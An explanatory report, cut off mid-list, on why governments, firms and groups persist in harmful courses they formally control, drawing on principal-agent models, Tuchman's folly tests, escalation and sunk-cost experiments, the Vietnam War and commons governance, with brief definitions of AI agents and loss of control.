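# Why societies persist in harmful courses they formally control, and what AI could change

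## What does it mean to control a course only in name?

Governments, firms and societies sometimes continue a policy or practice that seriously harms them, even though people know about the harm and someone has the authority to end it. Historians have treated this as folly. Economists look for the cause in incentives and in who knows what, while psychologists look at the difficulty of giving up a failing project. AI is relevant because software now makes or prepares decisions that people once made, and so stands between those in charge and what happens.

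Joseph Tainter, who wrote a much-cited book on the collapse of ancient societies, ruled out environmental mismanagement as a cause because he found it implausible that a complex society would let it happen. He reasoned that such a society has administrators and can move labour and resources, so it should handle a shrinking resource base well. The geographer Jared Diamond (2003) quotes this reasoning in *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?* but rejects the conclusion, because he thinks these societies did make the mistakes that Tainter thought they never would.

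In this report, a harmful course is a policy, practice or trend that a group continues even though it seriously harms the group by the group's own standards. Those standards are found in the group's laws, its declared aims or what its members ask for. Disapproval from foreigners or later generations does not make a course harmful.

Nominal control is formal authority to change or stop a course, whether or not using it would work. Effective control is the ability to change what happens by deciding to. A minister who can sign an order closing a programme has nominal control of it, but she lacks effective control if the programme would continue under another name.

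### Authority without control

Economists call the person who delegates a task the principal and the person who carries it out the agent. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) used these terms to explain how someone can have the right to decide without having effective control over decisions. They observed that shareholders have limited control over the board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

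Their model has one principal, one agent and several possible projects. Either party can spend effort on finding out what the projects would pay. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. If the principal finds out, she picks her own favourite, worth B to her. If only the agent finds out, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it, because a blind choice of her own could turn out far worse. His favourite brings her αB on average, where α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how far their interests agree. Her expected gain is

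E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where g(E) is the cost to her of finding out. Take E = 0.1, e = 0.8 and α = 0.5, figures that serve only as illustration. The principal then makes the choice in 10% of cases and the agent in 72%; in the other 18% neither knows enough and nothing happens. Before costs she gains 0.46B, and 0.36B of that comes from choices she did not make. She could overrule him every time. As long as she knows so little, she would be foolish to.

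Anything that lowers E, the probability that the principal is informed about the projects, gives the agent more control without changing anyone's title. Aghion and Tirole give overload, urgent decisions and oversight split among several superiors as examples. They also argue that organisations deliberately accept some loss of control, because an agent who expects to get his way has more reason to look for good projects. A gap between nominal and effective control therefore doesn't necessarily mean that something has gone wrong. The basic model assumes that the agent's preferred project always benefits the principal somewhat, so it explains second-best projects better than ruinous ones. The principal would accept a ruinous project only if she misjudged how closely the agent's interests match hers, or found out too late.

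In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener worried that feedback, the information about an action's effects that people use to adjust what they do next, could arrive too late. He compared an operator without timely feedback to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. His industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner can switch it off at any time, but he goes bankrupt making bottles he cannot sell because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped.

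The preprint *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals that are "not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. This requires the capacity to set and change goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough power and flexibility to deal with obstacles, and parts whose own goals do not conflict too much with the goals of the whole. The preprint leaves the meaning of "reliably" to context, which makes the definition loose on that point. The definition does show that control always belongs to someone in particular, so a council can have effective control over a river while the people who drink from it have none.

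Some social theorists would call all this a fantasy because they think outsiders can disturb a political system but never command it. These critics recommend instead watching how a system works and shaping the conditions around it. Chin and colleagues reply that this already comes close to what they mean by control. That seems right, and it suggests treating effective control as a matter of degree.

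Wiener's machines played checkers, but the later argument concerns language models and AI agents. A language model is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and answers, reasons and writes in words. An AI agent takes a series of actions towards a goal, often with tools such as a web browser or a company's files; *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that it does so "with little to no human oversight". (Economists usually use "agent" to mean a person or a firm, so "AI agent" is always written in full here.) In AI safety research, alignment means making AI meet intended behaviour, goals and values. Below, the word is used more broadly for the degree to which an AI or an institution does what the people it serves want. Aghion and Tirole's α is a simple measure of this.

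### Tuchman's tests for folly

The best-known attempt to distinguish self-inflicted harm from ordinary bad government is *The March of Folly* (1984), by the American historian Barbara Tuchman. She defined folly as policy contrary to the self-interest of the state or constituency concerned, and set three tests for it. People at the time must have seen the policy as counter-productive, "not merely by hindsight". A feasible alternative must have existed. The policy must also have been a group's and have outlasted any one political lifetime, because she thought misrule by tyrants was too common and too individual to offer general lessons. *A Review of Barbara Tuchman's "The March of Folly"* (Lambert Strether, 2022) reproduces the passage in full.

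After a short chapter on the Trojan horse, Tuchman applied the tests to the Renaissance popes who provoked the Protestant Reformation, the British ministers who lost the American colonies, and the United States in the Vietnam War. The definition of a harmful course given above keeps her requirement that a group pursue the policy, but drops her requirement that the policy outlast one political lifetime, since a firm can wreck itself in three years.

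Tuchman's critics mainly complain that she chose her cases with hindsight. If she did, whether we call the same stubbornness determination or folly depends on who won. The historian Gordon Wood, writing in The New York Review of Books in 1984, asked what follows if the people involved thought they were persisting "rightly and rationally". British ministers had plenty of warnings that they would fail in America, but so did the American revolutionaries, from frightened allies as well as enemies. John Dickinson, who was on their side, refused to sign the Declaration of Independence. Wood argued that if the revolutionaries had lost, one could write a chapter in Tuchman's manner about a free and prosperous people who attacked the strongest power in the world over a constitutional principle.

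The University of Sydney's review, *The March of Folly (1984) by Barbara Tuchman*, argues that every policy has critics and most institutions have outlived theirs, so the existence of critics proves nothing unless people can tell in advance which ones deserve a hearing. Kirkus Reviews thought that Tuchman had searched her sources for good quotations to show that alternatives were available, and had neglected how people of the time understood their situation.

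These objections seriously weaken her first test. If nearly every policy has contemporary critics, nearly every policy passes, and we are still judging policies by their outcomes. The objections also limit what her cases can show. To learn whether persisting despite warnings tends to end badly, we would also need to examine policies that continued despite warnings and succeeded, but Tuchman collected failures. Her chapters can show that such persistence sometimes ends badly and suggest how, but not how often.

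The objection is weaker when the people in charge themselves believed the course was failing but continued it. Private memoranda and minutes from before the outcome are therefore better evidence than outsiders' warnings. Experiments avoid the problem altogether, because the researcher sets the conditions before anyone knows the outcome.

### Cases that only look like persistence

Sometimes nobody knows that a course is harmful. Norse settlers in Iceland cleared the forest for pasture as they had done in Norway, where the heavy clay soil stays in place when bare. Icelandic soil is light volcanic ash, and by Diamond's account half of the island's topsoil had blown into the sea within a few generations. Nothing in the settlers' experience could have warned them at the start. People can also continue a course that began in ignorance after they learn of the harm. For nearly a century the United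 States Forest Service aimed to put out every fire by ten o'clock on the morning after someone reported it. In the dry West this let dead wood pile up and fed much larger fires. Foresters who understood this and kept suppressing fires because of the rule were persisting in a harmful course, whereas those who did so before anyone understood it were mistaken.

Honest disagreement, of which Wood's revolutionaries are an example, is harder to tell apart from control in name only. People may differ over the facts or over what counts as harm. The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber wrote in 1973 that a pluralistic society has no "undisputable public good". aelkus quotes the passage at length in *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*. Taken strictly, it would mean that there are no harmful courses, only courses that some people dislike. But groups do commit themselves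 to standards, such as a legal limit for lead in water, a budget, or a casualty estimate that was supposed to be the worst case. When a course breaches a limit that its defenders set, and they respond by moving the limit, honest disagreement becomes a less likely explanation.

The remaining lookalike is a course that harms many people but profits those who choose it. Until 1971, mining companies in Montana commonly dumped waste containing copper and arsenic into rivers and ponds, because no state law required them to clean up. After the state passed one, companies found that they could extract the ore and then declare bankruptcy before paying for the clean-up. Diamond puts the cost to the public in the billions of dollars. Economists call this an external cost because it falls on people other than those whose decision causes it. Diamond argues that such courses last because the winners are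 few and their profits are large and certain, while the losses are spread over so many people that each has little reason to fight.

The companies were doing well, so from their side there was no folly here. Strether makes this objection to Tuchman, arguing that states and constituencies have no self and hence no single self-interest. His example is George Washington Plunkitt of Tammany Hall, the political machine that long ran New York City. Plunkitt bought land on a tip that the city would build a park there, sold it at his own price and called the proceeds "honest graft". Reformers would have said that Tammany met all three of Tuchman's tests, but the immigrants who relied on its services might well have disagreed.

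The answer in such cases depends on whom the decision-maker is supposed to serve. A mining company owes the people downstream only what the law demands, but a legislature holds its authority on their behalf. If the legislature knows about the arsenic and leaves the law as it is, the state is continuing a harmful course, while the company is only profiting from one.

### Four conditions for stopping

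A group stops a harmful course when those with authority learn of the harm, when they gain by stopping, when enough of them act together, and when the group can bear the consequences of stopping. These four conditions are this report's own way of arranging the causes, not an established theory. Diamond's lecture, a forerunner of this arrangement, sorts failures into stages: a group fails to anticipate a problem, fails to perceive it, fails even to try to solve it, or tries and does not succeed. He thinks failing to try may be the most common and most surprising failure. The four conditions divide that stage in two, because people who don't want to stop and people who are waiting for others to act need different remedies.

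Suppose a town drinks from a river, and a plant upstream releases a solvent into it. The town's own safety limit for the solvent is 5 units, and the river often carries 12. A council of nine can withdraw the plant's permit with five votes. In each of the following versions, three conditions hold and one fails.

In one version, the council does not learn of the harm. An inspector takes monthly readings, and the works department averages them over the year. The plant shuts down every summer, so the average comes out at 4.8, and the councillors see only that number. This case differs from that of the Icelandic settlers because somebody in the town does know of the harm.

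The councillors might instead see every reading but stand to lose by acting, because lay-offs would come before the next election, while illness from the solvent takes fifteen years to appear. The council then has effective control but doesn't use it. The townspeople, who are the principals in this arrangement, have only nominal control.

Or suppose seven of the nine want the plant shut and would gain from closing it. But the owner has promised to spend heavily against whoever proposes the motion, so each of the seven waits for a colleague to go first.

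In another case, all nine council members are ready to vote, but the plant pays 60% of the town's taxes, and the town cannot keep its waterworks running without that money. Or the owner ignores the council's order, and the council must pay to enforce it, which it may not be able to afford. Such costs can grow until they produce lock-in, a state that is very costly or impossible to leave.

The public record is nearly the same each time. The council had the power to withdraw the permit, but the plant kept running. Someone who sees only this may well propose the wrong remedy, such as better sensors when a councillor fears for her seat, or a secret ballot when the council needs the plant's taxes.

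Stopping requires all four conditions to hold, so it can be unlikely even when each one usually holds. If each held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold together only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Real conditions are seldom independent, and one failing can make others more likely to fail. Councillors who would lose by closing the plant have little reason to ask how the works department calculates its average, and the town's budget depends more on the plant each year they don't ask.

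## Why do people with the power to stop a failing policy continue it?

A councillor who voted to license a polluting plant may be more reluctant to close it than a newly elected colleague, because closing it would mean admitting a mistake. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing choice because of what one has already put into it. When this tendency is strong, a group can continue a harmful course even though its leaders know the facts and would lose little but their pride by stopping.

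### Staw's experiment and its replications

The best-known test is *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), by the organisational psychologist Barry Staw. His 240 business students each played the chief financial officer of a declining company that had an extra $10 million to spend on developing either its consumer products or its industrial products. Half of the students chose between the two, while the others read that someone else had already chosen. Each student then saw results for the following five years, in which either the chosen line had become profitable and the other was still losing money, or the reverse. Finally, each student divided another $20 million between the two lines however they liked.

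Students who had made the first choice themselves and then seen it fail gave that division about $13 million of the $20 million. The other three groups averaged between $8 million and $10 million. Giving a struggling division more money can be reasonable, but students who had inherited the same failing division saw the same figures and gave it much less. Staw attributed the difference to self-justification, arguing that investing more let people keep believing their first decision had been sound.

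Researchers have since given the task to a language model, but its results are mixed even with people. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in the Economics and Business Review, translated it into Polish and analysed the answers of 365 people. Participants gave more to whichever line was doing well, and it made no difference who had chosen it. Staw had also asked the students who made the first choice to write a short justification of it. Białek and colleagues omitted this step because it is not part of the theory and because writing about a choice might help people remember it. The omission could matter, because an official who has signed a memorandum recommending a policy is arguably closer to Staw's students than to someone who only ticked a box.

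Other attempts do not settle the question. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, recreated Staw's key condition and found no escalation. Some participants cut the failing division's share, and others split the money about evenly. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a test on 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, but that escalation could occur without them. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the Polish attempt as failed and one from 2022 as mixed.

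Two newer studies are more favorable to Staw. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used the standard methods of experimental economics and found that people reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had made the investment themselves. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, reports "partial support". Pooled results from published experiments generally show that responsibility raises commitment, but they may overstate the effect because journals tend to prefer positive results. The effect is probably real in some settings, but smaller and less reliable than its fame suggests.

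### Money already spent

People might also persist because money has already been spent, even if someone else spent it. A sunk cost is one that no later decision can recover, so it should not affect the choice between continuing and stopping. Politicians often argue that it should. In 1981 Senator Denton said that ending the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal project that had already cost $1.1 billion, would be an "unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars".

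Arkes and Blumer (1985) quote him in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* before describing their ten experiments. In the most famous of these, students imagined running an airline that had spent 90% of a $10 million budget on a plane invisible to radar when a competitor began selling a better and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last million to finish the plane. Only 10 of 60 would have spent a million to start the same kind of plane from scratch.

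Arkes and Blumer saw that a plane costing $1 million in all might be a poor one, so they also asked about starting a $10 million plane. Again, 10 of 60 agreed. But in this version the company would have to find $10 million instead of $1 million. The original question is the only one in which spending $1 million more gets the company a $10 million plane, so someone who ignored past spending could sensibly finish that plane and refuse the other two.

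Arkes and Blumer's field study avoids this problem. The first 60 people to buy season tickets at a university theatre were randomly assigned to pay the full $15 or get a discount of $2 or $7. The researchers excluded six who had bought as couples. Over the first five plays, full-price buyers used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. The study measured how people used tickets they had actually bought, but it included only 54 people, and the early difference only just passed a lenient statistical test.

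Another of the experiments looks weaker than it first appears. Students imagined having paid $100 for one ski trip and $50 for another on the same weekend, and were told they would enjoy the $50 trip more. Of the 61 students, 33 chose the $100 trip. But when a different group imagined winning either trip free, 44 of 86 still chose the more expensive one. Perhaps the students took the higher price as a sign of quality, despite what the question told them about enjoyment. Having studied economics made no difference to the answers.

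Arkes and Blumer thought people persist mainly to avoid looking wasteful, and that this desire can also stop them from switching to something better. They asked students whether the owner of a printing firm should buy a bankrupt competitor's excellent press for $10,000. Of those told that the firm had just spent $200,000 on lorries, 77% said yes. When the firm had just spent that sum on its own press, 53% did, although the competitor's press offered the same proportional improvement in both cases. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, a later replication of related work by Arkes, reproduced two of the three studies it tested.

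Results with real stakes vary more. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) in which the same participants honoured sunk costs in imaginary scenarios but did the opposite when they made real investments. This evidence makes it rash to blame a war's continuation on sunk costs merely because its defenders mention them.

If responsibility for the first decision is the problem, an organisation could give the second decision to someone else. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tried this in a working organisation and found conditional support for it (*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions for the Management*). A newcomer may still feel bound by a predecessor's spending. In eight experiments with 6,076 participants, Olivola (2018) found that people honour sunk costs that others have incurred. For instance, they were more willing to keep eating a bland cake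 when someone else had gone to trouble and expense to make it.

### How bad news gets lost

Staw gave his students the bad results directly. In an organisation, someone has to report them, usually to a person who can affect their career. If a warning must pass through five levels of management and each manager forwards it 70% of the time, it reaches the top 17% of the time (0.7⁵). A warning can be lost without anyone lying, for example if one manager waits for better data or another moves it to an annex. Robodebt was an Australian scheme that used software to raise welfare debts. Officials left legal doubts about it out of papers for the cabinet.

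Measures of success also become less reliable when careers depend on them. American commanders in Vietnam judged progress partly by the number of enemy dead. For *The War Managers* (1977), Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed army generals who had served there, and 61% of those who answered said that units had often inflated the count.

Doubts can also go unspoken among people of equal rank. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis described how members of a close-knit group come to value agreement over assessing the alternatives realistically. They keep their doubts to themselves, take silence for consent, and put pressure on anyone who objects. His main case was the failed American-backed landing at Cuba's Bay of Pigs in 1961. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on President Kennedy's staff, had opposed the plan in writing but said little in the meetings, and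 the president's brother Robert took him aside and told him to stop arguing.

Janis's idea became more popular than its evidence warrants. He chose known disasters and looked for symptoms in them, so his work is open to the same criticism about hindsight that critics made of Tuchman, although he did compare the disasters with two successes. Later laboratory work gave little support to his claim that close-knit groups make worse decisions. In 1998, with more documents available, the psychologist Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam and argued that Kennedy and Johnson had been more concerned with their political prospects than with harmony.

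In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term preference falsification for misstating what one wants because of social pressure. Each person who hides a doubt sees only the apparent agreement of the others and concludes that she is alone, while her own silence misleads them in the same way. This can happen even among people who do not form a close-knit group.

Suppose ten officials all privately think a policy has failed, and differ only in how many colleagues must speak before they dare to. Two of them need one colleague to go first, and the other eight need 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 9. Nobody speaks, because each is waiting for someone else. If one of the first two becomes slightly braver and needs nobody to go first, she speaks, which is enough for the second official. Those two are enough for the third, and so on until all ten have spoken, even though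 nobody's private opinion of the policy has changed.

Kuran used this reasoning to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including the dissidents. His theory is hard to test because when nobody objects openly, a researcher cannot tell hidden opposition from real support. Comparing what people say in public with how they vote in secret ballots helps.

### When stopping costs the leader his job

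Even a fully informed decision-maker may prefer to continue. In a role-playing exercise from the 1970s, groups played the board of a company that sold a dangerous drug called Panalba. Armstrong's *Social Irresponsibility in Management* reports that none of the 57 groups with ordinary instructions would take the drug off the market, and 79% took steps to prevent its removal. In a questionnaire, 97% of respondents called such a decision irresponsible. The players knew what the drug did, but they saw their job as protecting the company. Since the customers bore the harm, the exercise is better evidence of how a role shapes choices than of why people harm themselves.

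A leader's interests can differ from his country's. Voters cannot easily judge whether a leader is conducting a war well, so they judge by the result and remove leaders who lose. A leader who is already losing therefore has little to fear from continuing the war and losing more. George Downs and David Rocke (1994) called this gambling for resurrection.

Suppose that continuing a war costs the country 10 and has a 20% chance of bringing a gain of 20. The country can expect

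0.2 × 20 − 10 = −6

so it should stop. The leader loses office if he stops. He keeps it, which is worth 5 to him, only if he wins. By continuing he can expect

0.2 × 5 = 1

against nothing if he stops. He continues, and no error of judgement is involved. If he fails and somehow remains in charge, he faces the same choice again and makes the same decision.

These figures assume that none of the country's loss falls on the leader. If he felt more than a sixth of it himself, he would stop. He would also stop if voters gave him more than a 20% chance of keeping office after making peace. With a chance q of keeping office, stopping is worth 5q to him, against 1 for continuing. The 20% threshold equals the chance of victory, however much he values office. But voters who reliably forgave defeats would give leaders less reason to avoid starting bad wars, a trade-off that Downs and Rocke consider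 central.

*The Decider's Dilemma* (Croco, 2011) found that leaders who had taken their countries into a war risked punishment at home for losing it, while successors with no ties to them largely escaped punishment. A new leader may therefore find it easier to end the war for reasons unrelated to pride. This pattern looks like Staw's but would call for a different remedy.

Persistence can also benefit decision-makers on a smaller scale. In four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that observers rated decision-makers who added to an earlier investment as more competent, warm and confident than those who did not. When there was no earlier investment, observers rated those who invested lower than those who did not. If voters or shareholders react like this, a manager who privately considers sunk costs irrelevant may still honour them because the audience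 rewards it.

### Quagmire or stalemate machine

The Vietnam War is a good case for comparing these explanations because an unusually large private record of it is now public. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg, a former Defense Department analyst, gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, the department's secret history of American decisions up to 1968. President Johnson's recorded telephone calls and many White House papers followed. More than 58,000 Americans and far more Vietnamese died in the war, and South Vietnam fell to the North in 1975.

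Schlesinger gave the "quagmire" account of the Vietnam War in *The Bitter Heritage* (1967). He argued that American leaders took one small step after another, hoping each would be enough, and stumbled into a land war in Asia that no president had wanted. If he was right, bad information and wishful thinking drove the escalation, and more accurate reports might have ended the war early.

Ellsberg rejected this explanation in "The Quagmire Myth and the Stalemate Machine" (1971). He had worked on the Pentagon Papers and found in them little hope among officials at the moments of decision. In November 1961, for example, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara advised Kennedy that South Vietnam would probably fall unless the United States sent substantial forces. Kennedy sent more advisers and equipment but no combat units, a step that would probably fail by McNamara's estimate.

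Ellsberg proposed that presidents had followed two rules. The first was not to lose South Vietnam to communism before the next election. The second was to avoid drastic measures, such as sending ground troops, until the first rule required them. Together these rules produce a stalemate, in which each president does just enough to avoid defeat for the time being. In the example above, the leader needed a victory to survive and had a 20% chance of it. If he can survive merely by postponing defeat, continuing may be worth nearly 5 to him instead of 1, and he can choose it without any false hope of victory.

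Later evidence supports much of this. In May 1964, months before the major escalation, Johnson told his national security adviser by telephone that he didn't think Vietnam was worth fighting for and didn't think the United States could get out. In December 1970, President Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, noted in his diary that Henry Kissinger opposed withdrawing in 1971 and preferred the autumn of 1972, so that any bad consequences would come too late to affect the election.

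The stalemate account does not explain all the evidence. Officials were genuinely optimistic in 1962 and for much of 1967. Ellsberg knew this, and thought that hope tended to grow after a decision and fade before the next one. Not every adviser thought victory was out of reach. In December 1965 McNamara put the chance of military success at one in three or one in two. Election timing does not explain Johnson's choices in early 1965, when he had just won by a landslide. Vice President Hubert Humphrey wrote to him that February that this was the safest year to cut their losses, and Johnson responded by shutting him out of discussions on the war. Johnson may have feared for his domestic programme in Congress more than for his next election. The Pentagon Papers draw mainly on Defense Department files, so they are better evidence of what presidents were told than of why they chose as they did.

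Personal responsibility for the first decision also cannot fully explain why presidents continued the war. Nixon inherited it, and more than 20,000 Americans died in it after he took office. Groupthink is hard to reconcile with the role of George Ball, the under secretary of state, who told Johnson repeatedly in 1965 that the United States could not win and would find it almost impossible to leave once casualties mounted. Johnson read Ball's memoranda and discussed them with him. Ellsberg's account fits the main turning points of 1961 and 1965 better than Schlesinger's, because the presidents had heard that the next step might well not work but were more afraid of the consequences of stopping.

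### When persistence makes sense

A defender of these leaders could reply that a discouraging forecast does not by itself justify stopping. Arkes and Blumer, following the management researchers Gregory Northcraft and Gerrit Wolf, give the example of someone who has waited a long time for a bus. That person may reasonably keep waiting, because the time already waited may indicate that the bus is more likely to come soon.

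Information still to come can justify going on even when the whole project looks like a loss. Suppose that a trial year costs 3 and has a 30% chance of showing that a programme works. Completing the programme then costs another 5 and brings 20 if it works, or nothing if it doesn't. Someone who had to commit to both stages now would expect

0.3 × 20 − 3 − 5 = −2

and should refuse. Someone free to stop after a bad trial would expect

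0.3 × (20 − 5) − 3 = 1.5

and should go on. The whole difference comes from the freedom to stop, so the argument fails for anyone who will not use it.

Stopping may also be hard to reverse. An army that leaves might have to fight its way back in, and a laboratory that dismisses its specialists may never rehire them. It can therefore be worth accepting some losses while waiting to see whether conditions improve.

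Reputation played a larger part in Vietnam. If a government gives way once, opponents elsewhere may expect it to give way again. John McNaughton, one of McNamara's closest aides, wrote in March 1965 that 70% of the American aim was to avoid a humiliating defeat that would damage the country's standing as a guarantor, and only 10% was to give the South Vietnamese a better life. Ball answered that failing to beat a small guerrilla force after a long war would damage that standing more than leaving would.

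Scholars still disagree about how much such reputations are worth. Daryl Press argued in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders in a crisis judge an opponent by its present power and interests and pay little attention to whether it backed down before. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo (2015) found, in data on many disputes, that countries that had backed down faced more challenges afterwards. Reputation can therefore be a real reason to persist, but it justifies a war only if the war might end well enough to protect that reputation.

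Investigators can use several kinds of evidence to judge whether a leader had sound reasons for continuing a policy. A leader who continues in order to learn should be able to say beforehand which result would make him stop, and the minutes should include it. He should also want accurate figures. In 1967 the American command in Saigon resisted CIA estimates that would have raised the official count of enemy forces, partly because it feared that the press would treat higher numbers as proof of failure. That resistance is hard to reconcile with waiting for information. If a new leader promptly stops the policy even though the forecasts haven't changed, the predecessor's personal stake was probably part of the reason it continued.

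A leader's forecast for a policy and personal stake in it often change together. In March 1968, after the Tet offensive had made officials less optimistic, Johnson declined to send most of the 206,000 extra troops his commanders wanted. On March 31, he announced a partial halt to the bombing of North Vietnam and said in the same speech that he would not run for president again.

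## Why do groups continue what nearly every member wants to end?

Johnson could have ended the American war in Vietnam by himself, whatever the consequences for him. In many harmful courses, no one person has that power. When hundreds of skippers overfish a bay, one who stops loses income but does little to save the fish. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which each party's best choice leaves everyone worse off if they all make it.

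### Ten boats

Ten boats fish the same bay. Each can make one extra trip a week, which earns that boat 4 but thins out the fish, so every boat, including that one, loses 1. If one boat goes, it gains 3 overall and the other nine lose 9 between them, so the fleet is 6 worse off. If all ten go, each earns 4 and loses 10, ending at −6, whereas each would have ended at 0 if none had made the extra trip.

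No skipper has miscalculated. If k other boats go out, she gets −k by staying in and

4 − (k + 1) = 3 − k

by going. Going is better by 3 whatever the others do. All ten skippers would vote to ban the extra trip, and without a ban all ten will make it. The two-player version is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, although both would serve less time if both kept quiet.

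The problem is different if only the first boat does damage. Suppose the extra trip crosses a spawning ground, where the first boat scatters the fish and reduces every boat's payoff by 6. If everyone else stays in port, a skipper gets 0 by staying and 4 − 6 = −2 by going, so she stays. If somebody else has gone, she gets −6 by staying and −2 by going, so she goes too. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Restraint is best for each skipper as long as the others restrain themselves, but a pattern in which everyone goes out can also persist indefinitely, because nobody gains by being the only one to stop. The ten officials in the previous section were in much the same position, each waiting for a colleague to speak first.

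Even in the assurance game, restraint requires a lot of trust. The skipper should stay in port only if the chance that all nine others will stay is above two-thirds. If each of them is 95% likely to stay, independently of the others, that chance is only 63% (0.95⁹), so she should go out. If each is 96% likely to stay, the chance rises to 69%, and she should stay too.

A meeting on the quay can supply the missing trust, because a skipper who means to cross the spawning ground gets −2 whatever the others do and so gains nothing by falsely promising to stay in. But in the original bay, every boat she persuades to stay in saves her 1, so she should promise restraint whatever she intends, and the others have no reason to believe her.

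A fine makes the extra trip unprofitable for her if it exceeds 3. If an inspector catches only one extra trip in four, the fine has to exceed 12. Repeating the choice every week can also deter her. Suppose all ten skippers stay in port every week until one breaks the agreement, and all ten go out every week afterwards. A skipper who breaks it gains 3 once and then loses 6 a week. If δ is the chance that fishing continues for another week, her expected later loss is 6δ/(1 − δ), which exceeds 3 whenever δ is above one-third.

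That threat is clumsy, since the boats can only punish a cheat by ruining the fishing for themselves as well. It works better between two parties, because each can respond directly to the other. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the winning program cooperated first and then copied its opponent's last move. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, attributes the failure to cooperate in the one-off game partly to the players' ignorance of each other's intentions. That explanation is wrong for the original ten boats, because a skipper who knew for certain that the other nine would stay in port would still gain 3 by going out.

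### Olson on size and concentrated interests

In 1739, David Hume described the problem using the example of a village that wants to drain a meadow. In the version retold in *On the Limits of Design* (Mökander, 2021), each villager looks for an excuse to avoid the trouble and leave it all to the others. Hume thought two neighbours could manage the job but a thousand could not.

The American economist Mancur Olson made this into a general theory in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He disputed the assumption, held by many political scientists, that people who share an interest will organise to pursue it. He argued that a member bears the full burden of her effort but gets only her share of the benefit, and that this share is usually smaller in a larger group. She does better to let the others do the work, which economists call free riding. In his view, large groups therefore need compulsion,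 like taxes, or what he called selective incentives, which are benefits that go only to those who contribute, such as the cheap insurance a trade union sells its members.

The boats can illustrate Olson's argument about unequal groups. If one owner has five of the ten boats, an extra trip by one of them earns him 4 but costs his boats 5 in total, so he keeps all five in port without any agreement. The five independent skippers still go out. Each of them loses 1 and the big owner loses 25, but he would have lost 30 if he had sent his boats out too. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small. He expected a group with one or two large members to get some of what it needs, with those members carrying most of the burden.

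The same reasoning underlies Diamond's point that a few people who each gain a lot often defeat many who each lose a little. A sugar tariff might cost each of 100 million households $10 a year and bring each of 1,000 growers $1 million. A grower can sensibly pay for a lobbyist, but for a household, an afternoon spent writing to its representative is worth more than the money it could save.

Experiments give more support to the idea that small shares discourage people from contributing than to the idea that large numbers do. In 1994 the economists Mark Isaac, James Walker and Arlington Williams compared groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100 people who could contribute to a common fund. When they held constant each person's return from her own contribution, the large groups gave at least as much as the small ones. Size alone therefore doesn't doom a movement with a million supporters, although outside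 the laboratory a bigger group normally does mean a smaller share for each member and makes cheating harder to notice.

### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's villages

In "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), the biologist Garrett Hardin imagined a pasture open to everyone. A herdsman who adds a cow gets all the profit from it and bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so every herdsman keeps adding cows until the pasture is bare. Hardin distrusted appeals to conscience, because people who respond to them are at a disadvantage to those who don't. He recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon".

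Hardin's "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968) was mainly about population. He thought that voluntary restraint in having children would fail because people who practised it would leave fewer descendants. Since then, the world average has fallen from about five children per woman to fewer than two and a half, without coercion in most countries. The cost of a child falls mainly on its parents, so population may never have fitted Hardin's model well. He later conceded that he should have specified an "unmanaged" commons.

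In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom used cases to argue that people who share a resource can sometimes save it with rules they make themselves. Many readers had concluded that only the state or private owners could do so. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 regulation barred villagers from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined violators and kept half of each fine.

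In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, about a hundred fishers had been fighting over the best spots. After some years of trial and error, they agreed to draw lots for named spots each September. Each boat then moved one spot east every day until January, and one spot west every day after that. A skipper due at a good spot would be there at dawn and would object loudly if someone else had taken it.

Hardin's remedy leaves open the problem of policing a commons, which is itself a collective action problem because everyone benefits from an inspector but would rather not pay for one. Both arrangements deal with this. In Törbel the official earned money by catching rule-breakers, and in Alanya the fishers watched the spots without extra effort.

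Ostrom also studied failures. In Bodrum, further west on the same coast, trawlers, small boats and part-timers serving tourists never agreed on limits, and kept adding capacity until much of the fishing no longer paid. From the comparison she drew eight design principles, conditions that most of the long-lived systems met and the failures mostly lacked:

- It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
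- The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more also pay more.
- Most users can take part in changing the rules.
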